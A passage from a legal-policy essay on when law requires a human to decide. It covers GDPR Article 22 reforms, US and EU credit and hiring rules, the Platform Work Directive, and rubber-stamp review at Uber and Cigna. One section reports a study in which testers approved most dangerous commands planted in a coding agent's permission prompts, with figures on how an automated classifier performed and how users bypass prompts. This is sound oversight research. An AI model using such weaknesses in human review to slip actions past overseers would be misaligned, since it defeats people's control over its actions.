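The wider contract exception is more serious. If the decision has to be necessary but automating it doesn't, the exception covers most of what a business decides about its customers. A lender has to decide on an application before it can lend, an insurer has to set a premium, and a phone company has to accept or refuse a customer. The customer would still have the right to ask for a human afterwards. A reasonable argument for the change is that a human could make almost any decision given enough staff and time, so under a very strict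 reading of "necessary" the exception would cover almost nothing. But the existing guidelines already avoid that result because they count only effective alternatives, so an employer with tens of thousands of applicants can automate its shortlist under the current wording.

The member states have gone back and forth on this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The June draft amended the article again. It restored the data subject's right not to be subject to these decisions, but its recital kept the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision that a human could also take. The recital adds that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one, but it leaves human decision-making out of that comparison.

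AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, an industry association's account, reports that the June draft came off the Council's agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but doesn't mention Article 22. The June draft is therefore evidence of where the Council was heading on automated decisions, but its wording may have changed since.

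According to White's summary, the Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to specify that information isn't personal for an organisation that can't itself identify the person, even if somebody else can. Under that change, a contractor that scored water customers by meter number, without access to their names, could have argued that it held no personal data and that Article 22 didn't apply to it. This would have reopened a version of the gap that the Court closed in SCHUFA.

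The European Parliament has yet to take a position. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described Parliament's camps as still far apart. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members had tabled to the package's data protection and ePrivacy rules. According to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, the responsible commissioner hopes Parliament will take a position in the first quarter of 2027, while an adviser to one member of Parliament expects its talks to run past February. Negotiations between the three institutions can start only after Parliament takes a position. Until they produce a new law, the 2018 wording and the Court's reading of it remain in force.

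### The British version

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. These keep the threshold but replace the general prohibition with duties on the organisation to tell the person about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The old prohibition now applies mainly to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. A machine may make a significant decision alone using even some of this data only with explicit consent, or if a contract or the law requires it and there is a substantial public interest.

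The Act also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as a similarly significant effect and as meaningful human involvement. A British government can therefore redefine "affects a person" for this purpose without passing another Act, though Parliament has to approve the regulations. This makes the test easy to update as the technology changes, or to narrow under pressure from an industry.

### Three actions at the water company

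Closing one household's valve for arrears, action (d), is the simplest to classify. It is a decision about the account holder, the agent makes it alone, and losing running water is significant on any reading. Under current EU law the company would need an exception. Few customers will have given explicit consent, and without a statute that leaves the contract. The company can say that it needs some way of enforcing payment, but a member of staff could review each disconnection, so full automation is hard to call necessary. The Commission's wording would remove that obstacle. The household would then get a human only on request, possibly after the water had gone off. (In England the issue doesn't arise, because the law has barred water companies from disconnecting homes for debt since 1999.)

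The rule on sensitive data makes a more careful system harder to operate lawfully. Suppose the agent checks a register of medical needs before it disconnects anyone, so as to spare people on dialysis. Its decisions now rely partly on health data, so the stricter conditions apply in both the EU and the UK. The company could ask customers for explicit consent when they join the register, but it would still have to meet conditions that don't apply to an agent that never checks the register.

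Action (f), merging two customer records, was unclear under the target test, and Article 22 clarifies it only in part. The records are personal data, so the GDPR applies, and the Court's broad notion of a decision could include a merge. Whether the effect is significant depends on whether the agent is right. If both records belong to the same woman, she will hardly notice, but if they belong to the father and son, a billing system that uses the merged record may soon send a disconnection warning to the wrong man. The company can't tell in advance which merges Article 22 covers without knowing which ones are mistakes. The GDPR's separate duty to keep personal data accurate fits the problem better, since it applies to every merge regardless of the consequences.

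For action (g), scoring customers for risk of arrears, the answer depends on how the company uses the scores. If it sold them to a landlord who rejected nearly everyone with a bad one, the case would closely resemble SCHUFA, and producing the scores would be a decision. If the scores stay inside the company, the analogy is weaker. The Court was concerned with a score passing from one firm to another, and a company that both scores and disconnects its customers can't claim that another firm holds the explanation. The disconnections would then be the decisions to examine, and the question would be whether staff did more than disconnect customers in order of their scores. British courts could take a different view of SCHUFA, because EU court rulings made after Brexit don't bind them. If staff use the scores only to choose whom to phone about a payment plan, the scores probably don't affect anyone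 significantly under EU or British law.

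## Credit and hiring law: when a human must decide

One argument for the people/things rule is that it would not add a new requirement, because the law already requires a human decision wherever someone's rights are at stake. Article 22 only partly supports this, since it allows a machine to decide alone under any of three exceptions. Credit and hiring law is a better test of the claim because legislators have dealt directly with refusals of credit and jobs, in the United States for about fifty years.

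Credit and hiring law has four tools, which are easy to confuse. A law can require a human to make the decision before it takes effect, as the strict people/things rule does. It can let a machine decide but give the person affected a right to human review afterward. It can require reasons for a decision, whether a human or a machine made it. Or it can require tests for discrimination, which compare decisions across groups, such as men and women.

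A law can require reasons, human review or statistics without requiring the others, and each catches different mistakes. Reasons let the applicant spot a wrong fact in the file, and a reviewer can consider a fact that the rule ignored. Only statistics can show that a hiring tool rejects older applicants more often, because each applicant sees only their own rejection.

### Refusing a loan by machine in the United States

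Suppose Daniel applies to an American lender for $6,000 to replace the car he drives to work. He moved out of his parents' house four months ago, and his credit file mistakenly includes the unpaid credit card debt of his father, who has the same name. A program scores the application and refuses it in four seconds.

The law allows the refusal to be automated. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and Regulation B sets out the details. Neither requires a human to decide. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the regulation's section on notices, with official comments, as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. That text provides for "automatic denial". If a lender's method rejects everyone with a bankruptcy on record, for example, the lender must name the bankruptcy as the reason.

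Daniel is entitled to an explanation. The lender must tell him the result within 30 days of receiving his completed application. A refusal is an adverse action, the US term for turning someone down or worsening their terms, so the notice must either state the specific reasons or tell him that he can ask for them within 60 days. The lender must give the main reasons, and it isn't enough to write that he fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

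A score has many ingredients, so the lender needs a way to pick the main reasons. One method in the comments compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 200 points, and the program scored Daniel like this:

| Factor | Daniel's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 70 | −30 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 35 | −20 |
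| Existing debt | 55 | 60 | −5 |
| Income | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Total | 170 | 205 | −35 |

Daniel fell furthest behind on payment history and length of residence, so the letter should give those two reasons. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but according to the comments, more than four are unlikely to help.

The letter can be very short. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that four months was too little, and it must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan. Daniel learns which facts counted against him but not what would have been enough. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice suggested explaining the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which would be more useful to him.

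The American rule, though, requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so a plausible reason that a language model wrote afterwards wouldn't be enough.

Regulation B gives a program more freedom than it gives a person in one respect. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor, as long as it doesn't count age against applicants who are 62 or over. A loan officer who judges applications individually may consider age only as evidence of something relevant, such as how soon the applicant's income will fall at retirement. The regulation's drafters evidently worried more about an officer's prejudices than about a validated formula, which is close to Huq's view and hard to reconcile with the people/things rule.

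The definition of adverse action also has limits that matter for the water company. Worse terms count only if the lender doesn't impose them on a whole class of accounts, a distinction much like the one in the Denver tax cases. Action on an account that is already in default doesn't count either. An American utility that bills customers after supplying them is extending credit, but when it cuts off a household for arrears, Regulation B doesn't require it to send a statement of reasons. (State utility rules usually require a warning.)

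### What the credit report law adds

Daniel's letter mentions his payment history, which he knows is good. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 helps him find out what went wrong. It requires anyone who takes an adverse action because of something in a consumer report to tell the person. The lender has to give Daniel the score it used and the name of the agency that supplied the report. It must also tell him that he can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate in it.

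Daniel orders the report, finds his father's debt on it and disputes it. The agency must investigate, normally within 30 days, and delete what it can't verify. If deleting the debt raises his payment history score from 40 points to 75, his total becomes 205 and he passes. But the lender doesn't have to reopen the first application, so he has to apply again, perhaps six weeks after he needed the car.

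The notice must also state that the reporting agency "did not make the decision" and can't explain it. This rule is nearly the opposite of the SCHUFA ruling, under which an agency's score can itself be the decision. Under American law, the lender gives the reasons and the agency provides the data, so Daniel has to put them together himself.

In hiring, an employer that wants to reject someone because of a consumer report must first send that person a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. This gives the applicant a chance to object before the employer decides, although the law doesn't require a human to make the decision. The rule resembles the water company's two-week procedure and shows that a law can protect someone in advance without requiring prior approval.

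### Which guidance on algorithms survived

Between 2022 and 2024 the CFPB issued three circulars about algorithms. In the first, as the National Law Review summarised it, the CFPB said that a lender can't excuse itself from giving reasons because its technology is too complicated, opaque or new. In the second, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders that use AI may not pick reasons from the checklist in its sample forms when none of them accurately fits. The third covered background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring.

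The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists all three as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Some guidance on other subjects remained, and Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) counted at least 33 documents still in place that June.

The withdrawal changed little for lenders. The bureau's official comments on Regulation B (*Comment for 1002.9*) still require accurate and specific reasons from anyone who uses a scoring system, with no exception for complex models, and the two credit circulars had mostly explained what that requirement implied. Withdrawing the hiring circular mattered more, because that circular treated many algorithmic scores of workers as consumer reports, which would make them subject to the FCRA's notice and dispute requirements. Courts must now decide from the Act itself whether those scores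 are consumer reports.

The larger change is that Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact as a possible violation of ECOA. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even unintentionally. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 expressly removed this long-standing provision. Several organisations have sued to restore it, but they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, and the loser will probably appeal.

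Giving reasons and requiring human approval are both poor substitutes for a discrimination test. Suppose a scoring model penalises old cars, and black applicants in that market tend to drive older ones. Each rejected applicant gets a letter that accurately gives "age of automobile" as the reason, but none of them can see the pattern. A loan officer who approved every refusal would probably miss it too, because each file looks reasonable on its own. Statistics could have been the basis of a case under the old rule, but now somebody has to show that the lender meant to discriminate.

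### The European right to human intervention

If Daniel lived in the EU and the dollar amounts were in euros, the relevant law would be the new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which applies from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 that aren't secured on property. Article 18 gives consumers a right to "human intervention" whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data.

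"Involves" is much wider than "solely" in Article 22. Article 18 applies even if a loan officer looks at Daniel's score and reads the rest of his file before refusing the loan, though Article 22 may not.

The directive entitles the applicant to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and how it affected the decision. He also has the right to give the lender his point of view and to ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses him credit, it must tell him without delay, and must also tell him that it used automated processing and how he can contest the result.

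This is a right to later review. Nobody has to look at the application before the program rejects it, but Daniel can then write that the debt is his father's, and a member of staff has to consider that. If the lender accepts the correction, he may get the loan without reapplying. He still needs the credit agency to correct its file, which he can demand under the GDPR, or the next lender will make the same mistake.

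The review would help him less if the debt really were his. In the preamble, the European Union (2023) notes that the lender need not grant the credit after a review. Article 18 also forbids lending unless the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. The reviewer can decide that the program gave something the wrong weight, such as a new job it left out, but can't approve a loan out of sympathy for someone who probably can't afford it. The rule is meant to protect people from debt, and it leaves less room for the mercy that supporters of human deciders often have in mind.

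Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, doubts that these safeguards will do much for consumers. One reason for doubt is that Article 18 sets no deadline for the review. A lender could take two months and arguably still comply, and by then Daniel may have bought the car with a more expensive loan.

Member states also have to write the directive into national law, and some are late. Austria did so in its consumer credit act of 2026, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a release from the Austrian retail trade association Handelsverband. Spain missed the deadline, as Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported the day after. A directive binds governments, and a consumer normally can't enforce it against a private bank until a national law exists. Until Spain passes one, a borrower there in Daniel's position has to rely mainly on Article 22.

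American and European law both allow a program to refuse Daniel first, and both let him discover the error and have it corrected. The American lender must give him a reason but doesn't have to discuss it with him, while the European lender must have a person listen to him, but only if he asks.

### Hiring: audits, notices and two states

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, allows employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

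Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool advances 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40, or 0.70. Auditors do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has met the audit requirement and can keep using the tool, though a plaintiff might use the figure as evidence in a discrimination suit.

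The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the city's rules don't require the employer to offer one, so a request may not lead to review by a human.

The law also applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool does this only if its output is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion or overrules other conclusions, including a human's. An employer can therefore decide that it needs no audit because its recruiters weigh several things. Having a human in the process can remove the discrimination test, even if the recruiter nearly always follows the tool's ranking.

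Employers seem to have made full use of this. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An outsider can't tell whether an employer uses a covered tool or how much weight it gives the output, so this doesn't prove that the rest broke the law. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Relying on complaints is poorly suited to enforcing this law because rejected candidates rarely know that a tool was involved.

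Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Employers may not use postcodes as a stand-in for such groups and must tell people when they use AI for these purposes. The Act doesn't require an audit or a human decision-maker, but an employer that doesn't test its AI risks learning only in court that the system discriminates.

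Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first broad state law on AI, would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions about people, including those on loans and jobs. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

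Colorado's old law relied most on a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the replacement eliminates. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the replacement also drops the compulsory impact assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

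Colorado's new law defines when it applies better than New York's does. It covers any decision that an automated tool "materially influences", so an employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter sign the tool's ranking. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but a rejected applicant now has to bring a case, whereas the old law would have required the company to look for discrimination itself.

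### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case on automated hiring began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Mobley is black, over 40 and disabled. He says employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

Workday argued that employment discrimination law didn't apply to it because it neither employed Mobley nor intended to. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense. Mobley alleged that the employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Lin also refused to distinguish between software and human decision-makers, because doing so could gut the discrimination laws.

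In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* says the action is believed to include millions of applicants. Workday challenged the claim again in January 2026, arguing, according to HR Dive, that the federal law on age discrimination gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, as two federal appeals courts had held. Employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the effect of the order that followed on 6 March as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

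The latest ruling, from June 2026, granted only part of Workday's motion, according to the title of Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026). The ruling concerned claims under Californian law, which protects more groups than the age statute does. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that Lin let newer claims continue, but held that the state's law doesn't cover applicants outside California who sought jobs outside the state. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

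The federal government has meanwhile changed its position. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance on algorithms that the commission later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. The order doesn't prevent private lawsuits like Mobley's.

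The case does not depend on whether Workday's customers should have had a human make each decision, though that would be possible. Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications over nearly five years. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about 10,000 years of full-time work, or some 2,000 recruiters over that period, spread across thousands of companies. But a recruiter with one minute per application would mostly follow the software's ranking, so any bias in the ranking would remain. If Mobley is right about the tool, he needs somebody to test and change it.

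### Platform workers: a human must decide

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive is the law in force that most closely matches the people/things rule. It covers employed and self-employed people, such as couriers and drivers, who find work through apps that organise it automatically. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's implementation of the directive, cites the EU institutions' figure of more than 28 million such people.

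Under Article 10(5), a human being must make "any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the contractual relationship or the account" of someone doing platform work, and "any other decision of equivalent detriment". The article has no exception for consent or contractual necessity, and the worker doesn't have to ask for a human decision.

The directive also requires platforms to give workers written reasons for suspending or closing an account, no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Platforms must evaluate their automated systems at least every two years, including for effects on equal treatment.

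Such strictness makes sense because a courier whose account closes on Friday evening earns nothing that weekend, and a successful complaint two weeks later comes too late to pay Monday's rent. The damage is immediate and falls on one identifiable person, like the disconnection in action (d).

But the strict rule delays action in an emergency. Suppose a passenger reports at three in the morning that the driver seems drunk. A program could suspend the account in a second, but the decision has to wait for someone on the night shift. The program couldn't just block new trips in the meantime, since that would also restrict the account. A large platform can afford night staff, and a delay of a few minutes may be acceptable. Still, the wait is needless if the report is true, and Article 10(5) has no exception for urgent cases.

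Drawing the line at named actions makes the rule easy to apply, but it can also miss serious harm, such as a program gradually pushing a worker out. A platform may let a program decide who gets which delivery and what it pays, subject to oversight and a right to an explanation. A courier whom the program ranks last every evening could lose most of their income without any action being taken against their account. They could argue that this was of "equivalent detriment", but they would first have to discover the ranking and identify a decision to challenge.

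Like most texts of this kind, the directive doesn't permit programs to act freely on things, so it supports only the half of the people/things rule that restricts actions affecting people.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Before the deadline, Parekh and Bell wrote in *EU Platform Work Directive* that it was uncertain how governments would do so, and CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had not taken any steps. As with consumer credit, a courier in a country without a national law normally can't enforce the directive against a private platform, so the right to a human decision still depends on where the courier works.

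Of the laws compared here, only the Platform Work Directive requires prior approval:

| Law | Trigger | Tool | Prior approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | A lender refuses credit or worsens someone's terms | Reasons | No |
| FCRA (US) | An adverse action relies on a consumer report | Notice of the source and a right to dispute it, before the decision in hiring | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | Automated processing plays a part in assessing creditworthiness | Reasons and later review on request | No |
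| Local Law 144 (New York City) | A tool substantially assists or replaces discretion in hiring or promotion | Discrimination test and notice | No |
| Human Rights Act (Illinois) | An employer uses AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal | Liability for discriminatory effects, and notice | No |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado, from January 2027) | A tool materially influences a consequential decision | Notice, records and human review | No |
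| Federal discrimination law (US), as in Mobley v. Workday | A hiring practice disadvantages a protected group | Discrimination test in court | No |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | A platform restricts, suspends or ends someone's account or contract | Human decider, reasons and later review | Yes |

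## What counts as a human decision

The Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide before a platform closes a courier's account. A platform might try to comply by paying someone to press "confirm" on each closure without reviewing it. Whether this counts as a human decision matters for any version of the people/things rule, because the rule's only protection is that a human decides.

A human decides an action only if that person has the information, time, competence and authority to decide otherwise, and sometimes does. For example, the water company employee who reviews the agent's proposals to disconnect households for arrears needs the payment history and anything the household has written, as well as the agent's recommendation. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft for organisations that have staff check an algorithm's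 output, gives the example of a risk score of 0.5. The score alone is little help to someone who doesn't know what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. Competence means knowing the company's rules on debt and illness, roughly how the agent reaches its recommendations, and where it tends to go wrong.

Authority has to exist in practice as well as on paper. In another of the Dutch examples, a manager sees at once that a monitoring program has sent an alert about the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to correct the system. Staff at Poland's job centres could correct the profiles that an algorithm assigned to unemployed people. But their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and they rarely made one because they feared punishment.

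The time a reviewer needs depends on the case. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, cites an estimate by the EU's border agency that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner calls it "quasi-automation" when people only rubber-stamp a machine's decisions, and lists seven signs of it, including too little time, poor qualifications and missing information. Legal liability is another sign, because the more of it a reviewer carries, the more likely it is that the organisation put the reviewer there to take the blame.

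The last condition, that the person sometimes decides otherwise, applies to the arrangement as a whole, not to each case. A reviewer who approves a correct disconnection has still decided it. But if the same reviewer approves 10,000 in a row, either the agent is extremely good or the reviewer isn't actually deciding, and the approvals alone aren't enough to tell which.

### The European and Californian definitions

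Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can escape it by adding a human reviewer, and it spends the least if that reviewer approves everything. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection regulator (AEPD), reprints a passage from the EU guidelines on the article, under which an organisation can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

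If "actual influence" means that the reviewer sometimes disagrees, this passage covers four of the five conditions and omits only time. The Dutch Data Protection Authority adds that human intervention becomes less meaningful as reviewers have less time, and it warns against daily targets. It sets no minimum review time because the right amount depends on the decision. The Authority published the final guidance in July 2025, as the Dutch government announced in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

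California defines human involvement in regulations that businesses must comply with from January 2027. The regulations give people rights when a business uses technology to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making in significant matters such as loans, housing and jobs. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes their three requirements for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

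Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* points out that a decision falls outside the definition if a reviewer meets all three requirements. A business therefore has much to gain from a reviewer who appears to meet them. The definition sets fairly high standards for what the reviewer must know and do, but it includes no minimum review time and no test of whether the reviewer ever disagrees. Nobody can review and analyse a loan application in one second, but a business could more easily defend a forty-second review, particularly if it has a written procedure telling staff to consider everything relevant.

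An earlier draft by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) also covered technology whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision. A customer would have kept the same rights whether or not a loan officer signed the refusal, which would have reduced the incentive to add a nominal reviewer. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism. The draft also had a drawback, because it would have treated a careful officer who relied heavily on a good score the same as a careless one.

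### Uber's risk team

The best-known ruling on token human review concerns four Uber drivers whose accounts the company closed for alleged fraud. Software had flagged the drivers, but Uber said its risk team investigated each case using internal protocols and its own experience. Uber also said two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this description and found "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

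The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion on 4 April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court (2023), a set of barristers' chambers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, Uber gave no examples or figures to show that the team, based in Kraków, had contacted drivers after a temporary block and used the conversations to decide whether to make the block permanent. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court held three of the dismissals to be solely automated and in breach of Article 22, but not the fourth, because Uber had interviewed the driver first.

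The lower court relied on Uber's account of its procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference. The appeal court's approach is much better, because a written procedure can satisfy almost any definition of human involvement. For example, requiring two employees to agree adds little protection if both start from the same fraud alert and neither looks for anything else.

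An interview with the driver is good evidence of a human decision because it can bring out facts the software didn't have, such as a faulty phone that made the driver's location jump. It isn't conclusive, because the interviewer may have had no power to keep the driver's account open. A case may also have been decided properly without an interview, for example by two employees who spent an hour on the file.

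Because the fourth driver had been interviewed, the court also rejected that driver's request for information about the logic of the automated decision. It held that the GDPR's right to this information applies only if the decision is solely automated. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the ruling, prefers the broader reading that Austria's regulator had adopted, since an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human finally makes. The Dutch court's reading has the odd result that someone can lose the right to an explanation of the software by getting a short meeting with a person.

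In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not carrying out the April ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined the company almost €825 million over a separate complaint, first brought on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, reports that Uber had deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings with no human intervention. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If the regulator is right about the facts, this case is easier than the 2023 one because there was no reviewer whose work a court would have to assess.

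### How often people catch a dangerous command

Courts usually see human review only after something has gone wrong, but an experiment can measure how often it works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who used the coding agent in a specially built environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. As usual, the agent asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.)

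The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated classifier that replaces these prompts in auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and missed only six that they blocked.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, so 110 got past both. This suggests that a human would add little as a second check behind the classifier, but people might read more carefully if they saw only the few commands that a classifier had flagged as doubtful.

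Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with alert fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even early on. Cutting the number of prompts would therefore help, but most of the problem would probably remain. Showing people a line of code and asking for permission may be a poor way to get them to think about what the code will do.

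Anthropic's figures from ordinary use also suggest that the form of the question matters. Users approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, and people can judge that more easily than a single command. The comparison is imperfect, though, because most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and someone who rejects a plan may simply want a different feature. The 97% approval rate is worrying only when considered alongside the experiment, in which the right answer was always to refuse.

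People also avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them all, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. A company can forbid its staff to do this, but it can't easily stop them from approving every prompt without reading it, which has the same effect.

There are several reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to the people/things rule. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting a year's work. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and its article doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. That number matters because a program that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053. Most importantly, the commands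 concerned things such as files and servers, and a reviewer might take more care over a decision that affects people, such as one about a family's water supply.

### Do people take more care over people?

A person who makes the final decision may still follow a discriminatory AI recommendation. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those with the fair system made less gender-biased choices, though their own preferences still influenced their decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's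 interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

Tiredness probably had little to do with this failure. As with the lender that penalised old cars, nobody can see such a bias in a single case, so the missing condition was information. More minutes per candidate wouldn't supply it, but changing the system helped.

A machine's output can also change how a reviewer sees the person affected. The Dutch Data Protection Authority cites a 2021 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which found that people are more likely to judge something a risk when they see an algorithm's risk score. A reviewer who is first told that someone is a "likely fraudster" reads the rest of the file differently, so adding a human doesn't give that person a second, independent opinion.

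In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported a case of hurried review at the American health insurer Cigna, where doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program compared each diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches. The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with the 25,000 hours they would have taken at five minutes each.

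Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive treatments and didn't deny anyone care, because the review came after treatment. Patients could still end up with the bill, and some sued that summer. In 2024 California passed a law, in force since January 2025, that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The law doesn't set a minimum time per case. Cigna's reviewers were already licensed doctors who presumably had the competence and authority to approve a claim, but they lacked time, and they had no information because they didn't open the files.

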